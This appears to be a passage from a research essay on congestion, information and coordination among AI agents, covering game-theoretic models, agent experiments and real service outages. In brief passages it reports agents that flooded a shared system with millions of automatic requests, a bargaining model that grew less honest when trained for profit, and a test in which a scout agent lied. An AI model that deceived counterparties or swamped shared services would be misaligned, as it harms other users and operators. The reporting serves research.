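The agents that jammed one road had different histories and never communicated, but they were copies of one model. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how strongly copies tend to agree. They asked people and 16 language models to answer open questions, for example by naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. One version rewarded any valid answer, another rewarded only answers that matched a second player's, and a third rewarded only answers that differed.

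When pairs were rewarded for making the same choice, two copies of a model matched 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for two people. When pairs were rewarded for making different choices, copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies too often picked the same obscure thing.

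Two different models agreed less often than two copies of the same model. Copies also agreed less often when they played different personas, wrote a long list of answers and then picked one at random, or ran at a higher "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random. But people were better at avoiding one another than the copies were, even when the copies ran at extreme temperatures. Telling a model that it was facing an identical copy made little difference.

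These games have two players and one round. The penalty for agreeing can grow with the number of copies, as Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, worked out for the *minority game*, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and the less crowded side wins. Suppose each player from a weaker model leans towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Each player from a stronger model spots the lean and takes the opposite side with probability q. If a share f of the players use the stronger model, the two pulls balance when (1 − f) × 2ε = f × (2q − 1), which gives

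f* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, that share is 25 per cent. Below it, the stronger players are in the minority and win. Above it, they keep a shrinking advantage if they divide between the sides as well as possible, but if they all keep the same rule, they become the majority and lose to the weaker players.

In an 11-player trial of Gemini 3.1 Pro against the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a single Pro player had a slight and uncertain advantage. Two or three Pro players had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite players. Chong and colleagues then gave every player a private random number each round, which they could have used to make different choices from one another. Few choices followed the number, and the advantage didn't return. The trial is small, and a control in which players shared a rule that ignored the crowd produced the same reversal, so the trial is better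 evidence that the Pro players acted alike than that they predicted the Flash-Lite players well.

This reversal could not happen in equilibrium, because a Pro player who was losing by making the same choice as the crowd could do better by choosing as the Flash-Lite players did. The theorem that better-informed users never do worse than uninformed ones relies on the same kind of switching.

Informed agents do no harm by acting alike when they should all do the same thing. With the two providers, this holds until half of all agents are informed. Beyond that, some informed agents should stay at A on bad days. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 agents are informed and all 800 leave A on bad days. They then wait 38 seconds at B, while the 200 uninformed agents wait 20 at A. Across good and bad days combined, the informed average 23.6 seconds and the uninformed 20, whereas in equilibrium both would average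 23. The uninformed agents would benefit from the informed agents' failure to split between the providers, much as the people did on the two roads.

If the informed agents made the opposite mistake, all staying at A because each expected the others to leave, everyone would wait as long as they would without the warning.

Variety also matters in studies of the related El Farol bar problem, in which people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't too full. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) recounts earlier work in which simple agents kept attendance close to capacity as long as their strategies were diverse, and attributes this to the diversity rather than to the agents' individual skill. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on the ratio of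 capacity to the number of agents. Chong and colleagues also cite experiments by Mori and Johnson in which language models coordinated worse than suitably tuned random choosers, though the experiments used only three or four agents at a time.

### When agents can watch one another

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, varied how much agents could see of one another. Ten copies of one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, played six games of 20 rounds each, 1,080 times in all. By default, an agent saw its own past choices and a summary of the last round. The researchers added as many as 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. With all 90 links, every agent could see the past choices of every other agent.

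Letting agents observe one another more clearly helped in two of the six games, one where a single agent's discovery was useful to all and one where the group had to hit a hidden total together. It made no clear difference in a third game, which the agents already played well, and it hurt in the other three. In a game where agents contribute to a common fund, for example, the group's score fell from 9,299 with no observation links between agents to 5,514 with all of them, as the agents copied one another's low contributions.

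The only congestion game was a version of the bar problem, in which each of ten agents goes to a bar or stays home. Each agent who goes earns 10 if at most six go, and loses 2 if seven or more do. Each agent who stays home earns 1. The group's total score, which counts later rounds slightly less, was 192 with no links, 196 with 25, 154 with 70 and 125 with all 90.

These scores are low. With six agents at the bar and four at home, nobody gains by switching, and the group would score about 820 over the game. If all ten stayed home every night, they would score 128. In another equilibrium, every agent goes with the same probability, and the expected score is also 128 because the bar is then no better than home on average. Identical agents that cannot take different roles may find it hard to beat 128, and the agents that could see everything did not quite beat it.

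The agents reacted sensibly to what they saw, tending to avoid the choice that the agents they watched had just made. But when many agents avoid the same choice at the same time, attendance swings. The pattern of links also mattered, even with the number of links fixed at 40. The group scored 163 when a few agents were at the centre of the network and 110 when the network consisted of two tight clusters with few links between them.

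This is evidence about one small model and one congestion game, as Ilami and Heydari acknowledge. They also told the agents that the bar was usually the better choice, because without that instruction the agents tended to stay home. The links showed agents what other agents had done, which is different from giving them early news of a fault.

### How the past is presented

Whether agents find an equilibrium can depend on how their records are presented. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) describes an experiment in which 18 agents running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, chose routes for 40 rounds. A language model has no memory between requests, so each request must contain the history of the game. The researchers varied whether this history was a full transcript or a short summary, whether it covered everyone's choices or only the agent's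 own, and whether it gave the agent's earnings or its *regret*, which is how much more it would have earned from the best available choice.

The first game had two equivalent routes, with nine agents on each in equilibrium. The average number on each route was close to nine under nearly every format, but there were large swings around that average. In a typical round, only about 15 per cent of the agents were on the emptier route with full transcripts and about 40 per cent with summaries, compared with 50 per cent in equilibrium.

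The second game added a free link between the routes. In equilibrium, all 18 agents use the link, which raises everyone's cost from 300 to 360, an instance of Braess's paradox. An average of 4.7 agents used the link when each received a full transcript of everyone's choices and its own earnings, compared with 17.7 when each received a summary of its own choices and regret. In an earlier laboratory experiment by Rapoport and colleagues, an average of 14.8 out of 18 people used the link.

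So the same AI model was far from equilibrium with one format and almost exactly at it with another. In both games, agents who saw only their own choices also changed routes less often, which fits the bar game finding that watching others can unsettle a group. In the second game, the summaries brought agents closer to equilibrium but generally lowered their earnings. A deployer who improved an agent's records might therefore make the routing model more accurate but leave the agents worse off.

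### Groups of up to 256

Wardrop's condition is meant for large numbers of small users, so groups of 10 or 20 agents are a slightly unfair test. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups by having each model write a strategy once, first in words and then as a short program, and letting the programs play. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini for strategies that favoured either the group or the individual. One of their motivating examples is a rate-limited service shared by many assistants, where each can hold back or take as much as possible and slow everyone down.

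The three games involved a common fund, a disaster that the group avoids if at least half its members contribute, and a shared stock, such as a forest, that regrows if players don't take too much. In one experiment, the researchers simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of someone whose agent was earning more. The table shows the groups' benefit after about 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 100 for the best.

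| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 91% | 15% |

The common fund game doubles each contribution and divides it among all the players, so a contributor gets back half of it in a group of four and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. In both cases the equilibrium is that nobody contributes, which was a good prediction for the groups of 64 but a poor one for the groups of four. Strategies written to benefit the individual had almost taken over the larger groups. Among the smaller groups, those that happened to contain only cooperative strategies did well enough for others to copy them.

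Self-interested equilibrium may thus describe a large population of agents better than a small one, if users drop the set-ups that earn less. The agents on the two roads faced no such pressure, since nobody replaced the ones that kept getting stuck in traffic. But the result depends on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, and real customers may not know how well other people's agents are doing. The games also let an agent choose only how much to take from a resource, not which resource to use.

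### A missing experiment

In all of these experiments, the resource behaves the same way throughout. Agents learn about past traffic, one another or a forecast, but never about a random fault. No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have given accurate, private news of an incident to some AI agents but not others. Ambrogio and colleagues study such private messages only in theory.

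Small changes to the two-road experiment would fill the gap. One road could slow down on randomly chosen days, and the researchers could tell a fixed share of the agents each morning. They could then compare the results with the exact times the theory gives for each group, as with the two providers. They could also raise the informed share past the point where all informed agents should switch roads, to test whether copies of one model can split up when they need to. Mixing models, or formats for the agents' records, would show how much of any failure comes from the agents being alike.

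## Users who differ and operators who run many agents

In the routing model, users differ only in what they know, and each is too small to affect the traffic. Neither assumption fits AI agents well. Delay harms some deployments much more than others, some can't act on a warning, and a single company may direct a large share of the agents using a service.

### When delay costs some users more

Suppose a second of delay is w times as bad for one group as for everyone else. Every route becomes w times as bad for that group, so its members still prefer the same routes and the equilibrium doesn't change. The total weighted delay does change, because the group's delays now count w times.

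This can turn a gain into a loss if the informed save time while the uninformed lose it, as in the example where the cost of road 2 rose with the square of its traffic. To four decimal places, everyone there pays 0.8486 when nobody is informed. When a fifth of drivers are informed, they pay 0.7833 and the rest pay 0.8542. Each informed driver saves 0.0653 and each uninformed driver loses 0.0056, so total cost rises if

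0.8 × w × 0.0056 > 0.2 × 0.0653, which means w > 2.9.

| Informed share | Saving per informed driver | Loss per uninformed driver | Total cost rises if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2046 | 0.00035 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.1586 | 0.00139 | 12.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.0653 | 0.00556 | 2.9 |
| 0.24 | 0.0276 | 0.00802 | 1.1 |

When few drivers are informed, the news does net harm only if the uninformed have far more at stake than the informed, because the harm to each uninformed driver grows with the square of the informed share. When that share is near a quarter, almost any extra stake for the uninformed is enough. On the two roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic, both groups save time, so the news is beneficial however the two groups are weighted.

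It also matters who gets the warning. With a fifth of drivers informed, being informed is worth 0.07 to an ordinary driver and 0.21 to one who is harmed 2.9 times as much by delays. If the warning were for sale, drivers with the most at stake would buy it first, so most of them would be informed. The harmful case arises only if warnings are allotted some other way, such as by the size of a customer's contract, or if users with a lot at stake have little money.

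### When groups have different cost functions

The theory still holds if all of a group's costs are multiplied by the same number. A more serious problem arises if groups weigh the parts of a cost differently, for example if crowding on a road bothers one group but hardly bothers another.

The potential function adds up the cost each driver faces when joining a road. The order in which drivers arrive doesn't affect this sum if they all have the same costs, but it can if groups have different cost functions for the same road. There may then be no single quantity that every equilibrium minimises. A fixed dislike of a road doesn't cause this problem, because it adds the same amount in any order.

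Milchtaich studied games with such personal costs in 1996. Acemoglu and colleagues report that later work by him and others showed the equilibrium may not be unique in these games, and that in 2005 he identified the networks where it is unique whatever costs the users have.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 agents, and each group has a fast provider and a slow one. Each agent waits for an answer from one of its group's two providers and also sends out two background jobs, whose delay it doesn't mind. The background jobs go to the other groups' slow providers if the agent uses its fast one, and to their fast providers if it uses its slow one. Every provider takes one second per thousand jobs, and the slow ones take half a second more.

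If everyone uses the fast providers, each fast provider has 1,000 jobs and answers in 1 second. The slow ones have 2,000 background jobs each and would take 2.5 seconds, so nobody switches. If everyone uses the slow providers, they answer in 1.5 seconds. The fast ones, now full of background jobs, would take 2 seconds, so nobody switches then either. Both patterns are equilibria, but waits are 50 per cent longer in the second. If users heard of a brief fault at the fast providers, they could all move to the slow ones, and they would stay there after the fault ended. If the agents gave all three delays equal weight, there would be only one equilibrium, with a quarter of each group using its fast provider.

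Users who choose among interchangeable providers don't have this problem, at least if they all have the same information. Suppose there were two equilibria with different loads. Some users must then have moved to a provider that is busier in the second equilibrium from one that is no busier. They liked the old provider at least as much when the new one was less crowded, so they have no reason to move. This argument works for any number of groups, whatever their costs. With only two providers, the loads are also unique when one group is informed and another isn't, because adding uninformed users to a provider never lowers its load on any kind of day.

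### When a warning reaches someone who can't act on it

A warning is of little use to a deployment that can't switch provider, install a fix or pause. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 agents choosing between providers A and B can only use A, because their software doesn't work with B. Acemoglu and colleagues assign an infinite travel time to any road a driver doesn't know about. The same method works for a provider that a customer knows about but can't use.

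If the other 200 agents are warned, the 800 still wait 26 seconds on average, and warning the 800 too doesn't change that. In the original example, being left out added three seconds to their wait. Here it adds nothing, but they wait 3.6 seconds longer than the 200 even when everybody has the warning. A provider could publish every notice to all its customers at the same moment without changing this gap.

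Information can also look less valuable than it is when some agents can't act on it. Suppose half the agents get the warning and 40 per cent of each half can switch. The same 200 agents then leave A on bad days. The average wait is 24.6 seconds for agents with the warning and 26 seconds for those without it. The gap between the two halves is 1.4 seconds, although the warning saves an average of 3.6 seconds for an agent that can use it.

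The agents tied to A at least benefit from warnings given to others, since they would wait 28 seconds if nobody were warned. A few agents tied to B would lose, because the 200 arrivals add two seconds to their wait on bad days, or 0.4 seconds on average. If all the other agents were informed and free to switch, half of them would move to B on bad days, and the average loss would be one second. The agents that can't leave B lose most in this case, even though it is the best outcome for the agents as a whole.

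Agents may also differ in how well they judge the information they receive. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie. Because the reports overlapped, an agent could catch the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, routing accuracy stayed near 85 per cent for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62 per cent for the Sonnet models.

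In another test, each of four agents held facts that the others lacked, and together these facts supported a different choice from the one their shared evidence suggested. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Giving an early warning to one agent in a team may therefore do little to help the team.

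### Agents that bargain for people

Bargaining experiments provide more direct evidence about unequal agents. Unlike in routing, a worse price for one side is a better price for the other, so total cost changes mainly when a deal falls through.

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that each employee had $100 to spend and that the agents closed deals without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Opus 4.5 or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

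For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic notes that completed deals aren't a random sample, so the price differences may overstate the effect of the model.

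The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a fair deal, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. That is too few people to rule out either no preference or a fairly strong one. The survey showed them their results from all four markets, so a customer who saw only one would have even less chance of noticing. The employees also didn't experience the consequences of Haiku's deals, because they exchanged goods according to one of the all-Opus markets.

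*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, the average price was 7 to 14 per cent lower when one of three weaker models replaced it as the seller, and 1 to 2 per cent higher when one replaced it as the buyer. The first figure, which the paper describes as lost earnings, is a fall in the selling price, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. The comparison covers only 39 negotiations that all the pairings completed, and their average price was $1.4 million, so property must dominate the result. These models are also old now. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), on supply-chain contracts, again finds that more capable models capture more of the available gains and more reliably avoid contracts that lose them money.

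Better information has not had the same effect as a better model. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had two copies of a model bargain over cheap goods for up to six rounds. The most the buyer would pay was always above the least the seller would accept. Standard theory predicts that if only one agent knows the other's limit, it will take most of the difference. With all five models tested, the uninformed agent took more, between 58 and 70 per cent. It typically opened with an offer beyond the other side's true limit, while the informed agent opened less aggressively and conceded more.

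In every case, the informed agent also did worse than the same model did in the same role when neither side knew the other's limit. It would probably have done better by ignoring what it knew, which informed drivers in the routing model can always do.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar in negotiations over a car with ten terms to settle, including price, colour and warranty. Giving the seller a ranked list of the buyer's preferences raised the buyer's average score from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 is the buyer's ideal deal. The seller's score fell from 0.45 to 0.40, although the fall could be chance. The sellers often identified the buyer's priorities correctly in their written reasoning, but then conceded those points without getting much in return.

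This weakness may not last. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximise its bargaining profit, and it struck better deals but became less honest. An agent trained that way might also learn to exploit what it knows about the other side.

Instructions have been a poor substitute for a better model. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on its prices or its chance of a sale. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books for employees in six offices, also found that the choice of model made more difference than the instructions. The market in *Project Swap* fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their own users. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

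*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies: giving everyone an agent that meets a basic standard, and creating a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It presents an easy solution as unlikely. Matching agents by ability could protect weak ones in a negotiation, but it would do little for them in a shared queue, where they wait behind stronger agents even if they never deal with them.

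### One operator with many agents

In the example where road 2 always costs 1, news of the day's conditions brought no benefit once everyone had it. An operator directing all the traffic would bear the cost of the congestion it causes, so it would choose the best division, sending half the traffic down road 1 on good days and none on bad days. This would lower the average cost from 1 to 0.875.

Much of this benefit remains when there are only a few operators. If n equal operators each minimise their own agents' total cost, road 1 carries n/(n + 1) of the traffic on good days. The average cost is 0.889 with two operators, 0.906 with three and 0.959 with ten.

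But the operator's customers may do worse than agents who choose for themselves. Suppose one operator runs half the agents, the other half choose for themselves, and everyone is informed. On good days, all the independent agents take road 1, while the operator sends only half of its own there. The average travel time is 0.875 for the independent agents and 0.9375 for the operator's. Both groups do better than they would without the operator, but any single customer would gain by leaving it.

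Concentration can also make outcomes worse overall. Suppose the operator runs all the informed agents, and they make up half the traffic. If they chose separately, all of them would take road 1 on good days. The operator sends only some of them there, equal to a third of all traffic. The uninformed can expect this and use road 1 more, so their traffic there rises from a quarter of the total to a third. They also use it on bad days, when nobody should. Road 1's load falls from 0.75 to 0.67 on good days and rises from 0.25 to 0.33 on bad ones, and the harm on bad days outweighs the gain on good days.

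| Informed share | Informed users' cost, choosing separately | Informed users' cost, under one operator | Average over all users, informed choosing separately | Average over all users, with one operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.938 | 0.944 |
| 0.67 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| 0.8 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 |

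The operator makes things worse when it runs between one third and two thirds of the traffic. In that range, uninformed users' travel time is 1 either way, so the whole loss falls on the operator's own agents. The operator would do better to let its agents choose for themselves, if it could convince everyone else that it would do so. Above two thirds, too few uninformed users remain to fill the space the operator leaves on road 1, so everyone gains.

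Catoni and Pallottino described paradoxes of this kind in 1991. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses built on their work in 2009 with examples in which competitors who combine end up worse off despite their greater market power, and in which traffic controlled by large operators is less efficient than a Wardrop equilibrium. The roads in these examples have no random incidents, so the paradox doesn't depend on unequal information. The three also proved that the paradox can't occur when all the operators are completely symmetric, which fits the steady improvement from ten equal operators to one.

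All of this assumes that an operator coordinates its agents, which owning them doesn't guarantee. When Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single company ran all the agents, but each was trying to get its own jobs through, so they behaved like the small, separate users of the routing model. To get the benefit in the table, an operator would have to decide centrally how many agents take each route, and some of its customers would have to accept the slower one.

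## When the amount of use responds to information

With fixed demand, a warning can move a request from one provider to another, but it can't create or remove one. Real customers can postpone a job or give up, and their software often retries failed requests automatically. When a service is fast or cheap, a customer may start ten agents on a task that would otherwise have had one. Some of these responses raise the total load and others lower it.

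### One resource and the option to stay away

Suppose there is only one provider, and people either use it or do without. Each use costs x + s, where x is the total amount of use and s is 0 on good days and 1 on bad days. Good and bad days are equally likely. People's benefits from a use are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the amount of use is 2 − c when the cost is c. At every level of benefit, a share λ of people know which kind of day it is.

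If nobody has the information, the average cost is x + 0.5. The amount of use settles where x = 2 − (x + 0.5), which gives x = 0.75 and an average cost of 1.25.

Suppose some people know, and let d be how much higher the cost is on bad days than on good days. The informed use the provider less on bad days, by λd in total, so d = 1 − λd, or d = 1/(1 + λ). Average use is still 2 minus the average cost, so the average cost stays at 1.25 for every λ. The uninformed meet less load on bad days and more on good days, by equal amounts, so they neither gain nor lose.

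Total cost is no longer a good measure, because it would count a person who gave up as a saving. A better one is *total surplus*, the benefits of everyone who uses the provider minus their costs. For the uninformed it is (1 − λ) × 0.75²/2. For the informed it is λ times the average of (2 − c)²/2 over the two kinds of day, when c is 1.25 − d/2 or 1.25 + d/2. The sum is

[0.5625 + 0.25λ/(1 + λ)²]/2.

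| Informed share | Use (good day, bad day) | Cost (good day, bad day) | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, 1.75 | 0.281 |
| 0.25 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.85, 1.65 | 0.301 |
| 0.5 | 0.92, 0.58 | 0.92, 1.58 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1.5 | 0.3125 |

Surplus keeps rising until everyone is informed (λ = 1), unlike in the fixed-demand examples, where wider information raised total cost. Informed users who stay away on bad days reduce the provider's load without adding load elsewhere. Informing everyone raises surplus on bad days from −0.094 to 0.125. It lowers surplus on good days from 0.656 to 0.5, because use rises from 0.75 to 1 when two thirds would be best, but this loss is smaller than the gain on bad days.

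Relief can't be the whole explanation, because drivers also relieved road 1 in the case where road 2 always cost 1. Taking road 2 was in effect a way of staying away. But that option was worth the same to everyone, so on good days informed drivers crowded onto road 1 until it was no better than road 2. Here benefits differ from user to user, so the crowding stops when most users still gain from their use.

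Informing more people also affects who uses the provider. When half are informed, an uninformed person with a benefit of 1.3 uses the provider on a bad day at a cost of 1.58, while an informed person with a benefit of 1.5 stays away. Informing everyone is better overall because the people who then stay away are those who lose least by doing so, even though informing half would be best judged by the load alone.

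### Models of drivers who can stay at home

Transport economists dropped the assumption of fixed demand in the 1990s. Emmerink, Verhoef and Nijkamp (1995), in *Network Efficiency and Drivers' Behaviour in an ATIS Environment*, called the assumption "a severe limitation" of earlier work on traffic information. In their model of a single road, uninformed people drive if the trip is worth at least its average cost, and informed people drive if it is worth at least that day's cost.

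They proved that information lowers the average cost of a trip, increases the average number of trips and leaves neither group worse off on average. The result requires cost and demand to be linear. An incident must never lower the cost of driving on the road or make that cost less sensitive to traffic, and some members of each group must drive on every kind of day.

The stay-away example is the borderline case, because its incident adds a fixed cost without changing how fast the cost rises with use. Suppose instead that the cost of a use is x on good days and 3x on bad ones. The average cost to the uninformed is then 1.33 if nobody knows which kind of day it is, 1.30 if a fifth of people know and 1.27 if half do. As at provider A, load falls on the days when extra load adds the most to the cost.

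Emmerink and colleagues also point out that only people whose decision depends on the news need to receive it. In the stay-away example, these are the people with benefits between 1 and 1.5, a quarter of the total. Telling only them would achieve the whole gain, while telling a random quarter of people would achieve 64 per cent of it. But a provider is unlikely to know who they are.

The gains are modest in any case. In their numerical experiments, information achieved at most about 40 per cent of the improvement available from charges that vary with the day's conditions. It did best when demand was moderately sensitive to cost. In the stay-away example, the best possible surplus is 0.417, so full information achieves 23 per cent of the possible improvement. A flat charge of 0.5 per use, with no information, would do more good than full information alone, raising surplus to 0.375 (counting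 the revenue). Adding full information to the charge would bring surplus to 0.406.

Emmerink, Verhoef and colleagues (1996) later modelled people deciding whether to buy the information, in *Endogenising demand for information in road transport*. They again found that nobody loses, but that a government may want to tax or subsidise the information, depending on its price. The stay-away example suggests why. Once half the people are informed, two thirds of the next buyer's gain is a loss to those already informed, which is a reason for a tax. If incidents triple the slope, the first few buyers mostly help other people, which is a reason for a subsidy. The best subsidy is zero if road charges already vary with conditions.

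*Information Policy in Road Transport with Elastic Demand* (1998) extends the analysis to two parallel roads, so that informed drivers can either change roads or stay at home. Both groups still do at least as well as before. The option to change roads adds a benefit only when few drivers are informed and incidents are severe. Informed drivers then gain much more than they would if they could only stay at home.

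All these results rely on linear functions, and I think that matters more than the fixed-demand assumption. If the cost in the stay-away example is x⁴ + s, with the power taken from the standard road formula, total surplus falls from 0.392 when nobody is informed to 0.381 when everyone is, and the average cost of a use rises from 1.11 to 1.14. People can still stay away on bad days, but the harm from extra use on good days now exceeds the benefit of their absence. For a service that slows down sharply near its capacity, the option to stay away doesn't guarantee that information is beneficial.

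### When nobody knows how many others will come

Demand can also vary for reasons unrelated to any fault. On 21 January 2026, users of one Claude model had errors and slow responses for almost an hour and a half. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) attributes the problem to allocating too little computing capacity to meet demand. A customer who knew that every server was working would still have expected too short a wait.

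*Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of uncertainty. Travellers know the roads but not how many people are travelling. An operator, such as a mobility service, sees the actual number and makes a public announcement according to a rule it committed to in advance. It aims to choose the rule that minimises the expected total cost.

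They identify exactly which road layouts make it best to always announce the number truthfully. For other layouts, vaguer announcements can do better. If demand can take only two values, they give a method that comes as close as desired to the best rule in a reasonable amount of computing time. Travellers in their model can't respond to an announcement by staying at home, so demand varies but isn't elastic. Modelling an operator whose announcement of a quiet day attracts more users would require demand that is both variable and elastic.

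### Retries

In the stay-away example, bad news reduces use, but software often reacts to trouble by sending more requests. Suppose a provider can handle 100 requests a minute, normally receives 80, and stops working for ten minutes. If every customer waits and then tries again, 800 requests are waiting when the provider recovers. It has spare capacity for 20 a minute, so it needs 40 minutes to catch up. If half the customers had given up, it would need 20 minutes.

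Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, described an incident of this kind. Fin's failed jobs began to accumulate in a retry queue at 18:11. By 18:23 the company had reversed the change that caused the problem and new conversations went through normally, but overall processing did not return to normal until 19:07.

Repeated attempts add more load than a single delayed one. If software tries each failed request three more times, a complete failure quadruples the traffic just when the service can least handle it. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 3 February a faulty configuration change stopped many people from logging in to ChatGPT. Retries then put extra load on other systems and slowed the distribution of the corrected configuration. Most regions had recovered by 1:03 p.m., but one took until 3:05. OpenAI also reported that on 20 April retries, caching and routing amplified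 an overload in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests.

A system can even stay overloaded after the original fault is fixed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business that October. Engineers repaired the failed database at 2:25 a.m., but a second system then had to reconnect to a very large number of servers. Attempts took so long that they expired, and each expired attempt added work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". The second system recovered at 5:28 a.m., after engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of its machines.

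An incident notice could prevent some of this if software that read it stopped retrying. The risk then moves to recovery, when all the waiting software may start again at once. Something similar happened inside Google's cloud in June 2025. According to Google's report, as reproduced by its customer Ventrata, restarting tasks overloaded a database by all calling on it at once, and the largest affected region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. The tasks lacked *randomised backoff*, in which each task waits a random and increasing time between tries. Random waits would be especially useful for AI agents built on the same model, because they otherwise tend to make the same choice at the same time.

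Operators can also forbid retries. OpenAI switched off some retries during an overload on 10 February 2026. After the outage a week earlier, it had planned "circuit breakers", which stop software from calling a service that keeps failing.

### Surges on the alternative

With fixed demand, 20 requests that leave one provider arrive as 20 requests at another. Suppose the second provider can answer 100 requests a minute and normally gets 70, so it can absorb the 20. If the newcomers send every request twice as a precaution, the provider gets 110 and refuses 10. If every refused request returns a minute later, and another 110 arrive each minute, the provider refuses 20 in the second minute and half of all attempts by the tenth.

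The clearest documented case of diverted traffic overwhelming the alternative involves network links, not AI. Cloudflare (2025), which delivers and protects websites, reports that on 21 August 2025 one customer's requests doubled the traffic from Cloudflare to an AWS data-centre region and filled the direct links. Ten minutes after the surge began, AWS started to steer traffic away from some of those links, and the links that received it filled up too. Congestion eased only after Cloudflare limited the customer responsible, more than two and a half hours after the surge began. One direct link had already been running at half capacity, and the connection to the alternative links was due for an upgrade, so there was unusually little spare capacity for the diverted traffic. AWS, as a single large operator, could also have checked for spare capacity before diverting traffic, which many small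 customers reacting to a notice could not do.

Failover, the automatic switch from a failing system to a backup, also caused trouble in the October AWS outage. Faulty health checks led load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, to take working capacity out of service. Connection errors then increased for applications that had too little capacity left for their load. AWS solved the problem by turning off automatic failover, and it planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way.

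The closest case among AI services is an incident with GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. In September 2025, Copilot stopped using a supplier of Claude models that was having problems and moved the load to other suppliers. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2025) reports that 7.83 per cent of requests to Claude 3.7 and 0.46 per cent of requests to Claude 4 failed during the switch. It attributes the reduced availability to the switch but doesn't mention whether the other suppliers were overloaded.

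Other switches went smoothly. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025) records that the company successfully switched to another supplier after one slowed Fin down in June 2025. For about an hour and a half in February 2026, 6 per cent of Copilot's requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 failed, and automatic notices directed the affected users to other models. This is close to the situation in the routing model, and GitHub's *Incident with Copilot* (2026) reports no effect on any other model.

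ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, Anthropic to an unspecified infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. None of these explanations indicates that users switching from one service overloaded another, although Anthropic's is too vague to rule this out.

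As of early December 2026, I know of no AI provider that has blamed an outage on customers who had left another provider. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a provider can see its traffic rise without knowing where the new requests would otherwise have gone. But the successful switches show that a surge is avoidable when the alternative has spare capacity.

Even asking which services are available can create load. In an incident GitHub (2026) reported in August, software began requesting Copilot's list of models more often. An internal check reached its rate limit, and about 4,066 users saw errors in one hour, although the models worked normally.

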